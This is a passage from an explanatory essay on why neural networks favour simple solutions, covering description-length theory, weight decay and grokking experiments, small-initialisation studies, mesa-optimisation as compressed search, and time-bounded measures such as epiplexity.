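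Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this into a theorem about description length. Their two-part code gives a hypothesis a codeword of length log(total volume / volume of the weights that nearly match it), using a tolerance proportional to 1/n. If the network can represent the true distribution exactly and the examples are independent, the code exceeds the ideal length for the data by

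λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. Here m is a second number describing the shape of the region, and it usually matters much less than λ. Older MDL results assume that each distribution corresponds to just one setting of the weights, which is false for neural networks.

They also tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from many stages of training. They compressed models with up to 6.9 billion weights, using methods such as rounding the weights, until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. Models with larger estimates of λ were harder to compress, and for rounding, the relationship was roughly linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of a large Transformer, so the agreement is mainly evidence that two imperfect measures of complexity track the same thing.

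### Simple does not mean short

λ depends on how well a program tolerates errors as well as on its length, so a small λ doesn't always mean a short program. Suppose a learner's weights control how reliably a computer reads each symbol of a program, and ε is the chance that it misreads one particular symbol. If a single misreading changes the answer, the output probabilities are wrong by about ε, the loss rises as ε², and the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If the program still gives the right answer after one misreading, the loss rises no faster than ε³ and the symbol adds at most 1/3. More generally, if the program can tolerate s misreadings, the symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2).

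A program can gain this tolerance by repeating its calculation three times and taking a majority vote, which makes it longer and slower. If the contributions add up, a 100-symbol program with no protection has λ = 50, while a 120-symbol program that tolerates one misreading of any symbol has λ of at most 40, so the Bayesian learner would prefer the longer program. "Simple" in this theory therefore includes robustness to errors, and a network with a small λ may not have found the shortest procedure.

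The standard theory also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the training data. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a limit that removes this assumption. Take any weight setting w* as a reference, and let C be −log₂ of the fraction of weight space that gives nearly the same predictions as w* on every possible input. A Bayesian learner's total expected loss over N examples, in bits, is then at most

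C + Nε + (expected loss of w* on the same examples)

where ε is now the allowed difference between two predictions' log-probabilities. The proof keeps only the part of the prior that imitates w*, whose share is 2^(−C), and ignores the rest. The inputs can come in any order and from any source. The price is that C counts only settings that match w* everywhere, whereas λ counts settings that do well on average over the training distribution.

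The guarantee is weaker for a network that stops learning after training. Suppose C is 1,000 bits, w* predicts perfectly and ε is negligible. Each time the learner favours the wrong label, it loses at least 1 bit, and more if it is confident. It can therefore make up to 1,000 low-confidence mistakes, or fewer confident ones, and all of them could come after the inputs change. The learner recovers only because it keeps seeing correct labels and updating on them.

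Bushnaq also asks whether a uniform prior over weights resembles a uniform prior over programs with limited time and memory. He expects that a learner using programs can match one using networks, apart from the extra bits needed to describe the architecture. With some architectures, a learner using networks probably can't match one using programs, and he hasn't managed to prove that it can with Transformers that write out intermediate steps. The difficulty is stopping unused weights from interfering with the program, whatever values they take. Shaw and colleagues avoided this problem by designing a special prior for their universal code.

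### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

A Bayesian learner considers the whole space of weights at once, while gradient descent follows a single path from its starting weights. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD behaves almost like a Bayesian sampler, but Peleg and Hein object that the argument relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks.

There is better evidence that SGD favours large volumes nearby. Each small batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights jitter. In a narrow valley of the loss, the jitter pushes them up the steep sides, which on average drives them towards wider parts of the valley. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, measured the effect in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They found paths of low loss between separately trained solutions,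 and the loss curved more sharply in the middle of each path than at its ends. When they placed a network partway along a path and let SGD move it only along that path, it drifted back towards an end, even where this raised the loss slightly. Smaller batches and larger steps, which both increase the jitter, made it drift faster.

The same force can stop SGD from exploring. The sharply curved middle of a path between two solutions acts as a barrier even when the loss there is low, so the network tends to stay in the region it reached earlier in training. SGD can therefore favour wide areas within a region without visiting different regions in proportion to their volume.

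Jitter also can't explain most of the advantage that Pakman and colleagues measured. Gradient descent on all the training images has no jitter from batches, yet it was more accurate than SGD in 16 of their 18 comparisons and beat random selection in all of them. Peleg and Hein's results suggest that larger margins between the classes could be another source of the advantage. As their networks became wider, SGD's solutions had larger margins and were more accurate on new images, while the margins of the guessed networks grew only slightly.

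## Weight decay and the change from memorising to computing

Most training recipes combine gradient descent with weight decay and start the weights at small random values. None of this involves description length. But once a network fits its training data, the loss hardly changes the weights, while weight decay keeps shrinking them. If small weights can hold only short programs, weight decay will shorten the network's description as a side effect.

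### How small weights limit program length

In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat proves a result of this kind for looped Transformers. These apply the same layer over and over and gain a new memory slot each time, so they can run any program. Their weights have fixed precision, meaning that each is a multiple of some step size δ. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity K, Musat considers all the networks that compute it and finds the smallest possible sum of squared weights, measured in units of δ². As K grows, the ratio between this sum and

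K / log₂ K

approaches 1. A weight of size δ adds 1 to the sum, so for a 1,000-bit program the formula gives 1,000/9.97, or about 100 unit weights.

The first half of the proof turns a network into a program. Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the sum, so a network with a sum of N has at most N nonzero weights. After units with no incoming weights are deleted, at most roughly N units remain, so stating which unit a weight comes from takes about log₂ N bits. A list of all the weights therefore takes about N log₂ N bits, plus a smaller amount for their values and a fixed program that runs the network from the list. K can't be greater than this total, which sets a minimum for N.

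The second half turns a program into a network. Musat stores the program in the positions of the nonzero weights in a large, mostly empty grid, where every weight is either 0 or δ. Each nonzero weight could be in any of many positions, so its position carries about log₂ K bits. A small circuit reads one entry of the grid per loop, and the rest of the network runs the program. The theorem requires fixed precision, because otherwise a single tiny weight could hold a whole program in its decimal places.

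The theorem is about very long programs. For a 1,000-bit program, the grid in the proof would have only 121 entries, and it is too small to hold the program until the program reaches about 65,000 bits. Even for a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 unit weights, while the construction in the proof uses about 375,000. The figure of 100 weights therefore illustrates the formula and is not an estimate of what a real network would need.

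Musat also applies the theorem to training. Suppose we find the global minimum of the usual loss plus a penalty on the sum of squared weights. The two-part description of that solution is close to the shortest one, in the same limiting sense, provided that the penalty per unit weight is about log₂ of the shortest description's length. This is about 10 bits if the shortest description has 1,000 bits and 20 if it has a million, so the right strength of weight decay depends on the task.

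The theorem covers only the best solution, which gradient descent may not find. It also doesn't show that a prior favouring small weights, such as the Gaussian prior that corresponds to weight decay, behaves like the Solomonoff prior, and Musat doubts that it does. If we draw each weight independently in wider and wider looped networks, either the number of nonzero weights grows without limit, so that networks with small sums become vanishingly rare, or it stays finite and almost none of the networks ever produce any output. Mingard and colleagues, by contrast, measured a bias towards simple functions in small networks without loops.

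### Circuit size instead of program length

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates the weights of networks with residual connections and no loops to the size of a circuit, measured by its number of AND, OR and NOT operations. Finding the smallest circuit that fits some data normally takes something close to a brute-force search. Jacot proves that the problem is easier in one respect for functions that are hard to approximate, meaning that halving the error requires a circuit more than four times as large. The average of several such functions is at most a constant factor harder to compute than the functions themselves. This is close to convexity, which lets an optimiser reach the best solution by always moving downhill.

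Jacot's measure of a network's complexity adds up the absolute sizes of its weights, counting a weight more if it affects the output more. A network with a low score can lose most of its connections and become a small circuit, and a small circuit can be turned into a network with a low score. But going from a circuit to a network and back can square the number of operations. If the best circuit has 1,000 operations, minimising the score only guarantees a circuit with at most about a million operations, ignoring constants.

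Ordinary weight decay doesn't minimise this score, and Jacot leaves to future work a proof that gradient descent can minimise something like it. Circuit size also differs from program length, and the difference matters for reasoning. A short program that repeats one step a million times needs a circuit with a million copies of that step, whereas a looped network can reuse the same weights.

### Grokking on modular arithmetic

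The best-known evidence that weight decay leads networks to learn rules comes from grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen cases long after a network has memorised the training cases. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022. In one experiment, a small Transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible problems. It got the training half right within about 1,000 steps but needed around a million to get the other half right.

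In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what a one-layer Transformer had learned after grokking addition modulo 113. It had trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers, and its weights carried out this procedure:

1. Turn each number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number, and store the angle's sine and cosine.
2. Combine the sines and cosines of the two numbers to get those of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
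3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 only for the correct answer.

With k = 1, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, almost tying with the correct answer. With k = 40, the same wrong answers score −0.61. The network added the scores for about five values of k, and only the correct answer scored highly on all of them.

This procedure is much shorter to describe than a table of the training answers. The table takes about 26,000 bits, while the procedure takes a description of the trigonometry plus less than 30 bits to choose five values of k. Nanda and colleagues also found that the trigonometric circuit grew gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor, and that accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

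### What determines the delay

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) derives the delay before generalisation exactly for linear models. Moving the weights in some directions changes the predictions on new data but not on the training data. The training loss is flat along these directions, so only weight decay moves the weights along them, and it does so slowly. In the paper's modular addition runs, the delay scaled as predicted.

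*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested different strengths of weight decay on arithmetic modulo 97, with ten runs at each setting.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average steps to grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 | – |

The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay if the weights have to shrink by the same factor. Raising weight decay tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.0, made grokking six times faster, so the prediction is roughly right. It also implies a delay of over 100,000 steps at 0.01, so those runs may have ended too soon. At 1.0, the paper's measure of weight size fell by about 90% between memorising and grokking. The failures at 5.0 are consistent with Musat's condition that the penalty has to suit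 the task.

Other results suggest that the squared size of the weights is not the main factor. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties and still found grokking on modular addition. With a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, the sum of their squares rose while the network generalised. This contradicts the idea that grokking is just a fall in squared weight size. The network's description may still have become shorter, because that penalty tends to set many weights to zero and leave a few large ones.

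*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that weight decay helps mainly by preventing a rounding problem. A network that fits its training data can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its outputs, until the computer rounds the probability of each correct answer to exactly 1. The gradient then disappears and learning stops. The paper also cites earlier work that observed grokking with a squared-error loss and no regularisation. If this account is right, weight decay may only keep training going long enough for some other bias to produce the rule.

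Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that grokking doesn't require weight decay. Each input in their model has one core feature of small size ε, which always reveals the label, and many noise features unrelated to the label. Each noise feature has its own weight, but the core feature's weight is a product of two numbers, u and v, which grows slowly when both are small. The model quickly fits the training labels using chance correlations with the noise features, and the core feature takes over after a time of order 1/ε.

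In this model, weight decay can prevent generalisation. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, the core feature reaches about 1 − 1,000λ of its ideal strength, where λ is the amount of weight decay. It keeps 90% of its strength at λ = 0.0001 and none at λ = 0.001, where Gning and Dohmatob saw no grokking. The shortest rule uses only the core feature in both cases, but that feature is a small input, so it needs a large weight, which the penalty discourages. A weight penalty is therefore a poor measure of description length when the useful information comes in a weak signal.

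### Starting with small weights

The size of the initial weights also affects whether a network learns a rule. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (not the Zhangs cited earlier), trained Transformers to apply two operations in a row to a number x. Four symbols stood for the operations: 1 adds 5, 2 adds 1, 3 subtracts 2 and 4 subtracts 8. Of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols, 14 had correct labels in training, while (3, 4) had the deliberately wrong label x − 6 instead of x − 10. The researchers held out the last pair, (4, 3), to see which answer the network would give.

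A network that had learned the individual operations would answer x − 10. One that had learned that order doesn't matter would copy the mirror pair and answer x − 6. Networks with small initial weights mostly answered x − 10, and those with larger ones mostly answered x − 6. Deep networks with even larger initial weights also failed on new numbers for the pairs they had trained on.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by counting the mappings each solution has to store, which is four for learning the operations and ten for ignoring their order. They also found that in two-layer networks that composed the operations, the first layer combined x with each operation separately. In the other two-layer networks, the first layer merged the two operation symbols first, which made (3, 4) and (4, 3) look alike.

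The experiment distinguishes between two kinds of generalisation more than between reasoning and memory. Order doesn't matter for the correctly labelled pairs, so the answer x − 6 follows a real pattern in the data. The researchers also trained each network at nine learning rates and reported the best score for each of the two answers, so the scores show what a network can learn at a given scale more than what it usually learns.

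Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, removed the false label and held out both (3, 4) and (4, 3). This is a cleaner test, because no trained pair subtracts 10. They set the standard deviation of a layer's initial weights to d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer. For d = 1,000, the common setting γ = 0.5 gives 0.032 and γ = 0.8 gives 0.004. With weight decay fixed at 0.01, they found three kinds of network:

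| Example of γ | New inputs for trained pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.5 | Good | Poor |
| 0.8 | Good | Good |

Stronger weight decay had a similar effect to smaller initial weights. The weight matrices also became simpler from the first kind of network to the third, with the incoming weights of many units lining up in a few directions. On COGS, a language test with new combinations of familiar words and structures, networks with large and small initial weights both exceeded 99% accuracy on familiar combinations after 20,000 examples. Networks with small initial weights and stronger weight decay still did clearly better on new combinations. In another test, the researchers trained networks to add numbers from 0 to 999 but left out every sum in which both numbers were between 400 and 600. Networks with small initial weights or strong weight decay generally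 got the omitted sums right, while those with large initial weights or weak decay made errors.

In *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) studied how early training produces this preference. They trained a network on a dataset that mixed two tasks. In one, each of ten symbols added a fixed amount to a number. In the other, pairs of ten different symbols had random answers that the network could only memorise. At γ = 0.3, the network learned both tasks at the same speed and made no progress on held-out combinations of the adding symbols. At γ = 0.8, it learned the addition task, including the held-out combinations, much sooner than the memorisation task.

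Their explanation is about how the symbols' vectors move early in training, not about description length. When all the weights are tiny, the vector that represents a symbol first moves in a direction set by the average of the answers that occur with it. An adding symbol that stands for a larger number has larger answers on average, so the vectors for these symbols soon spread out in order. The symbols with random answers all have about the same average, so their vectors stay alike and the network can't distinguish them. By this reasoning, modular addition should get no such early ordering, because each number occurs with every answer equally often. That would fit the long delay before grokking.

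### When weight decay matters, and when smaller is worse

*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) tested the timing of weight decay on a harder version of the task. Each of the eight operations was a random rearrangement of 16 symbols, so the order of two operations usually mattered and copying the answer from the mirror pair didn't help. A two-layer Transformer trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs. The table gives its average accuracy on the other 19 over three runs. All the settings with weight decay used the same total amount, so decay was four times as strong in the short windows.

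| Steps with weight decay, out of 20,000 | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| All | 91% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |

Strong weight decay in the first few hundred steps seems more likely to do harm than to have no effect. Ali concludes that it has no effect because it shrinks the memorising and composing parts of the network equally. That can't fully explain the results, because moving the first window by only 400 steps raised accuracy from 15% to 93%, although the two windows have 4,600 steps in common. If the earliest decay had no effect, those common steps should have worked in both cases. Constant decay of 0.003 or more also reduced accuracy to about 15% at most initial scales, and the windows used 0.004.

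Ali also found that smaller initial weights can be worse. At a scale of 1.1, where 1 corresponds to γ = 0.5 in Zhang and colleagues' formula, all 12 runs reached at least 84% on unseen pairs. At a scale of 0.5, only 8 of 12 exceeded 50%. In Ali's simplified model, the composing part multiplies two sets of weights, so halving the initial scale makes that part grow four times more slowly. The product of u and v in Gning and Dohmatob's model grows slowly for the same reason. Some of the failed runs might therefore have succeeded with more training.

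The timing effect did not appear on modular arithmetic, where constant weight decay led to grokking five times faster than decay applied only in a window. SCAN tests whether networks can turn commands into actions, and no schedule worked on a version in which the word "jump" appeared only on its own in training. Zhang and colleagues had reported better results on SCAN with small initial weights, but they held out "turn left" instead of "jump".

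Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, applied both changes to language models with 0.9 billion weights, trained on 600 billion tokens, and 2.4 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. The table shows their scores with the usual settings, then with smaller initial weights and ten times as much weight decay. GSM8K and MATH are sets of maths problems, and MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects.

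| Test | 0.9 billion weights | 2.4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 21.8 → 40.2 | 52.8 → 63.8 |
| MATH | 5.9 → 11.5 | 34.3 → 35.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 57.7 → 67.2 | 70.4 → 76.9 |
| MMLU | 49.9 → 52.5 | 60.4 → 64.4 |
| Average of 15 tests | +4.6 | +3.4 |

The gain on GSM8K is large, but in the larger model the gain on MATH almost disappeared while the gain on MMLU grew. This looks more like a general improvement than a specific shift from memory to reasoning. Hang and colleagues changed weight decay and the size of the initial weights together, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects. For the larger model they raised γ only from 0.5 to 0.58, partly because smaller initial weights made training unstable, so weight decay probably accounts for much of the gain there.

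### Combining stored facts

A rule such as modular addition needs no stored facts, but many questions require a network to combine facts it has memorised. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained Transformers to do this in two ways without writing out intermediate steps. Composition chains two facts, such as who someone's mother is and where she was born. Comparison looks up the same property of two things, such as two people's ages, and determines which is greater. In both cases the networks learned to draw new conclusions only through grokking, with training that continued far past memorisation.

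The networks then had to use facts that they had learned but never combined with others in training. They succeeded at comparison and failed at composition, probably because of where a Transformer stores its facts. To compare two facts, it can look up both in the same layers at the same time. To compose two facts, such as when finding where someone's mother was born, it has to identify the mother first, and by then the calculation has passed the layers that hold her birthplace. It needs a second copy of that fact in a later layer, and training doesn't create the copy if no training question uses the fact in the second step.

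Sharing one set of weights among all the layers removes the need for a second copy, which also shortens the network's description. Wang and colleagues suggested sharing knowledge across layers, and *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that Transformers with shared weights can compose facts in unseen cases after long training. On familiar kinds of questions, though, a network that had not grokked followed the same steps as one that had. According to the paper, grokking fits memorised facts into an existing reasoning path, and a grokked network may generalise to new facts less well than its circuit suggests.

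## When the shortest description is a reasoning procedure

Modular addition has a short rule, and a network can find it with enough training. Many researchers expect something similar for reasoning in general. They assume that some procedure with a short description produced the data. A memorised table gets longer with every new example, while the description of the procedure stays the same length. If training favours short descriptions, then with enough data it should find the procedure, which also works on new cases. Whether this happens depends on what else fits the data, and on whether what is short for a program is also short for a network.

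### A table, a shortcut and a rule

Suppose a learner that follows MDL has to encode n yes-or-no labels and can choose among three hypotheses:

- A table of the labels takes n bits.
- A shortcut that is right 95% of the time takes 50 bits to state. Correcting its mistakes takes about 0.286 bits per label, which is the entropy of an event with a 5% chance, so the total is 50 + 0.286n.
- The true rule takes 200 bits to state and makes no mistakes.

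| Labels | Table | Shortcut | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **50** | 64 | 200 |
| 300 | 300 | **136** | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 336 | **200** |

The table is the shortest description up to about 70 labels, the shortcut from there to about 524, and the true rule beyond that.

A more accurate shortcut delays the switch to the rule. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, it gives a shorter description than the rule until about 1,860 labels, and if it makes no mistakes on the training data, it does so for any number of labels. This is why "always answer 0" beat the correct rule in Lattimore and Hutter's example. A shortcut that is right only 75% of the time never gives the shortest description, so the learner goes straight from the table to the rule at 200 labels. More data therefore leads to the rule only if it includes enough cases where the shortcut fails.

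Tom Marty and colleagues develop this trade-off in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* and test it on images of handwritten digits. Small networks had to decide whether each digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour did so in three-quarters of the images. The researchers trained networks on datasets of different sizes, then shuffled the colours or the shapes among the test images to see which the networks relied on. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

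To predict where the switch would come, the researchers measured each feature's description length as the prequential regret of a network trained on images in which only that feature was informative. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch.

This is good evidence for the trade-off but weaker evidence that networks are biased toward short programs. The regret reflects how quickly a network learns a feature, so Marty and colleagues in effect used the speed of learning each feature separately to predict which one networks would use when both were available. A feature with a short program could still have a high regret if networks learn it slowly.

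Their other main experiment shows how more data can do harm. Shape gave the right answer only 85% of the time, and colour alone was useless. But a pattern of pixels at the edge of each image revealed how to interpret the colour, so a network that memorised 100 such patterns could predict every label. Networks relied on shape with a moderate amount of data and stopped relying on it with more. In the earlier example, suppose that 15% of the labels break the 200-bit rule, so that describing n labels with it takes 200 + 0.61n bits, and that a memorised cue takes 2,000 bits and predicts every label. The cue becomes the shorter description at about 2,950 labels. If the cue is missing or means something else in new data, the learner would have done better with fewer labels.

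Marty and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that pretraining on varied data shortens the description of complex rules because the network already contains some of the parts. If the true rule took 80 more bits to state instead of 200, it would give a shorter total description than the 95% shortcut after about 105 labels.

### Search as a compressed policy

For some tasks, the short procedure may be a search. A table of good chess moves would need an entry for every position, whereas a program that looks ahead needs only the rules, a way to judge positions and a loop. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that a bias towards simplicity therefore makes training more likely to produce networks that search, which they call mesa-optimisers. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger said that a system counts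 as an optimiser if it searches internally according to some objective.

They also give a simple model of when learned search pays off. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend across N different environments. It can spend all of them on tuning the network's behaviour, which gives P/N bits per environment. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every environment, and use the rest for tuning. The total for each environment is then

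x + (P − f(x)) / N

Suppose P is 1,000, and building a search procedure uses 400 of it and adds 20 bits in every environment. With 10 environments, tuning alone gives 100 bits per environment, while search and tuning together give 80. With 100 environments, tuning alone gives 10 and the combination gives 26. The combination is better once there are more than 20 environments, because training builds the search procedure once and the network uses it in all of them. For the same reason, the true rule becomes a shorter description than the table of labels once there are enough examples.

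The model assumes that the search procedure is equally hard to build however varied the environments are. This seems optimistic, since a procedure that works in very different environments is probably harder to find. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a post based on the paper, Hubinger and colleagues say they chose to present theoretical considerations rather than concrete examples.

One objection is that search takes a lot of computation. The Alignment Forum post *inner search processes are not compute efficient* suggests that gradient descent may instead select for systems that control their surroundings directly, as a thermostat does by comparing the current temperature with the desired one. The post concedes that simplicity could still favor search in tasks with few regularities, such as finding a way through randomly generated mazes.

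Another difficulty, raised by a commenter in the discussion *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, is that a simple goal isn't enough, because a bias towards short descriptions applies to the whole optimiser, including its search machinery. That machinery has a short description only if the network can reuse its weights for each step, so looped networks, or models that write out intermediate steps, are better candidates for learned search.

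### Deep learning as program synthesis

Program synthesis means searching for a program that fits some data. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, proposes that deep learning succeeds because it does this efficiently, with a bias towards simple programs. If so, gradient descent gets results similar to those of Solomonoff's method, though it works very differently. Furman describes a program as a solution built from small pieces that each take only a few inputs, as logic gates do; a piece that took all the inputs would just be a lookup table.

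Besides grokking, Furman's main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues studied in 2020. They found that units detecting wheels, windows and car bodies feed into a unit that detects cars. The same edge detectors help recognise many kinds of object, much as a program reuses a subroutine.

Furman also argues from what networks can represent. Approximating an arbitrary smooth function takes a number of weights that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A network that classifies million-pixel photographs must therefore exploit some structure in the problem. Composition is a plausible candidate, because a network of moderate size can represent anything that a logic circuit of moderate size can compute. Mathematicians have also constructed functions that require exponentially more units in a shallow network than in a deep one, and these functions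 are usually computed step by step.

Furman acknowledges that none of this shows that training prefers programs. The evidence shows that networks can learn compositional solutions and sometimes do, but not that they are consistently biased towards simple ones. Most trained networks also look messy inside. Furman replies that a neuroscientist who probed the transistors of an old games console's processor would also see a mess, even though the processor runs programs. That is a fair answer, but it also means that looking inside most networks can't yet confirm the hypothesis.

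Furman identifies two gaps in the theory. The first is that we lack a definition of which program a network is running. Programs are discrete, while weights vary continuously. If we gradually change one network's weights into those of a network running a different program, its behaviour changes smoothly, and there is no clear point at which a new subroutine appears. The second gap is that the theory doesn't explain gradient descent's speed. Even the most efficient known versions of Solomonoff's method take exponential time, so gradient descent must be exploiting something we don't understand.

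Readers commenting on the essay raised cases where gradient descent does not find a short program. One is parity, which generalises rule B in the three-bit device. The network receives n bits and must determine whether a particular k of them contain an odd number of 1s, but the input does not indicate which k. According to one reader, networks learn this in roughly nᵏ steps. By that estimate, learning a rule that depends on 10 bits out of 50 would take about 10¹⁷ steps, even though the rule takes only about 33 bits to specify.

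The same reader recalled an experiment in which a network had to combine the answers to k easy image problems in this way. The network stopped learning at around k = 4 when trained on only the final answer, but managed up to k = 20 when given targets for the individual problems.

Furman agreed that the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is large, and gave an even harder case. A pseudorandom function has a short program, but its outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. Gradient descent can't learn the function in a reasonable time, because that would break the cryptography that relies on it. A Bayesian learner with unlimited time could find it, since some setting of a large enough network's weights contains the program. These examples limit the hypothesis to programs that gradient descent can reach by small improvements, and a program's length doesn't tell us whether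 gradient descent can reach it that way.

### Short rules that take a long time to apply

Even when a learner has found the shortest description, using it may be impractical. *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* (Bengio and Hu, 2023) divides reasoning into knowledge and inference. Knowledge is held in a world model, which should be compact so that it generalises to new situations. Inference finds answers consistent with that model, and the part of the system that does this may have to be huge. For example, the rules of Go are few and simple, but playing at champion level takes a very large network.

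Bengio and Hu propose training the world model and the inference network separately. The world model can generate unlimited practice questions, so the inference network can be very large without overfitting. They thought that language models reason unreliably because a single network both models the world and does the inference. They doubted that scaling would solve this, though larger models have since become much better at reasoning. They apply the preference for simplicity only to the world model, which limits what minimum description length can explain. For example, a learner that found the shortest description of recorded Go games might know the rules and still play badly.

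Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the objection mathematically. They consider problems whose answers a computer can check, such as proving a theorem. A program that tries every possible answer and checks each one is very short, and it eventually solves any such problem that has a solution. It counts as reasoning under the definition used here, since it is a multi-step procedure that works on unfamiliar cases, and only its slowness makes it useless.

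How slow it is depends on description length. In the 1970s Leonid Levin showed how to search through all programs while giving more time to the shorter ones. If the best program for a task is ℓ bits long and takes time T, this search takes at most about

2^ℓ × T

If the best program is 50 bits long and runs in a millisecond, the limit is about 36,000 years. If earlier experience makes the program easier to describe, perhaps because the program reuses familiar parts, its length might fall to 20 bits, which would lower the limit to about 17 minutes. Each bit saved halves the search time. Achille and Soatto conclude that the benefit of learning for problems with checkable answers is speed, and that the logarithm of the speed-up equals the information that past data provide about the solution.

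Achille and Soatto also derive how much a model has to learn. If finding a solution from scratch takes 2⁴⁰ steps and the model has time for only 2³⁰, it needs at least 10 bits of useful information from its training. If it has time for all 2⁴⁰ steps, it needs none. A model with enough computation could therefore get a perfect score by brute force without having learned anything that helps elsewhere. They call such models savants, and recommend a training reward that falls as the model takes longer.

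The result concerns what a model needs to learn, so it doesn't predict what training will produce. An ordinary network that answers in one pass through its layers can't use brute force, because its architecture already limits running time. The warning applies more to models that can write very long chains of intermediate steps. Achille and Soatto give no experiment in which a model becomes a savant as it grows.

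They see a sharp conflict with MDL because MDL penalizes information in the weights, while a fast reasoner should store as much useful information as it can. Someone who knows the laws of physics still benefits from remembering roughly how fast a feather falls, even though the figure is wrong in a vacuum.

The conflict is narrower than this suggests. Under MDL, a stored routine adds to the description length only once. If a 1,000-bit routine shortens each solution by 20 bits, storing it shortens the total description over more than 50 problems, and the 20 bits saved also make each search about a million times faster. Minimizing description length conflicts with speed mainly for knowledge that a short program could work out from the rules given enough time, such as which chess openings are good. Storing this knowledge adds bits to the description and saves almost none, but it can save an enormous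 amount of computation.

Achille and Soatto also prove that data from a source with a K-bit description can speed up search by a factor of at most 2ᴷ. They infer that learning helps reasoning most when the world is complex, contrary to the usual view that simplicity makes learning easier. But this maximum is about 10³⁰ even for K = 100, so learning could still be extremely useful in a simple world.

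### Epiplexity

AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from games against itself. Its training algorithm and the rules of chess both have short descriptions, so the Kolmogorov complexity of its weights is low. Yet the weights take up megabytes, and they contain a great deal that people would call knowledge of chess. Finzi and colleagues resolve the puzzle by limiting the time that a description may take to run. They consider only programs P that finish within a time limit T and choose the one that minimises

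|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

This is the two-part code again, averaged over possible datasets X. Epiplexity is the length of the chosen program, and it measures the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract. Time-bounded entropy is the average number of bits needed for the data given the program, and it measures what looks random to that learner. When the time limit is tight, the shortest rule may be too slow to run within it, and the best description is then a longer program full of precomputed knowledge.

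Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The rule is therefore one of the 256 functions from three bits to one, and takes only 8 bits to state. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, for three rules.

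| Rule | What happens | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The pattern slides along the row | Low | Low |
| 30 | The row looks random | Low | High |
| 54 | Recognisable structures move and interact | High | Medium |

Rules 15, 54 and 30 are equally easy to predict with unlimited time, because we can apply each one 48 times. The language models learned rule 15 quickly, made steady progress on rule 54, and made no progress on rule 30.

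The result for rule 30 counts against the argument that networks find short procedures. The rule is short, and applying it 48 times to 64 cells takes only 3,072 updates, which an ordinary computer finishes almost instantly, but the models still failed to learn the procedure. They may have had too few layers to carry out 48 steps in succession, or training may have failed to find the steps. In another experiment, with only 8 steps, a Transformer learned to predict rule 30 perfectly. So the measured epiplexity partly reflects what a particular kind of network can learn, and a different learner with the same amount of computation might find much more structure.

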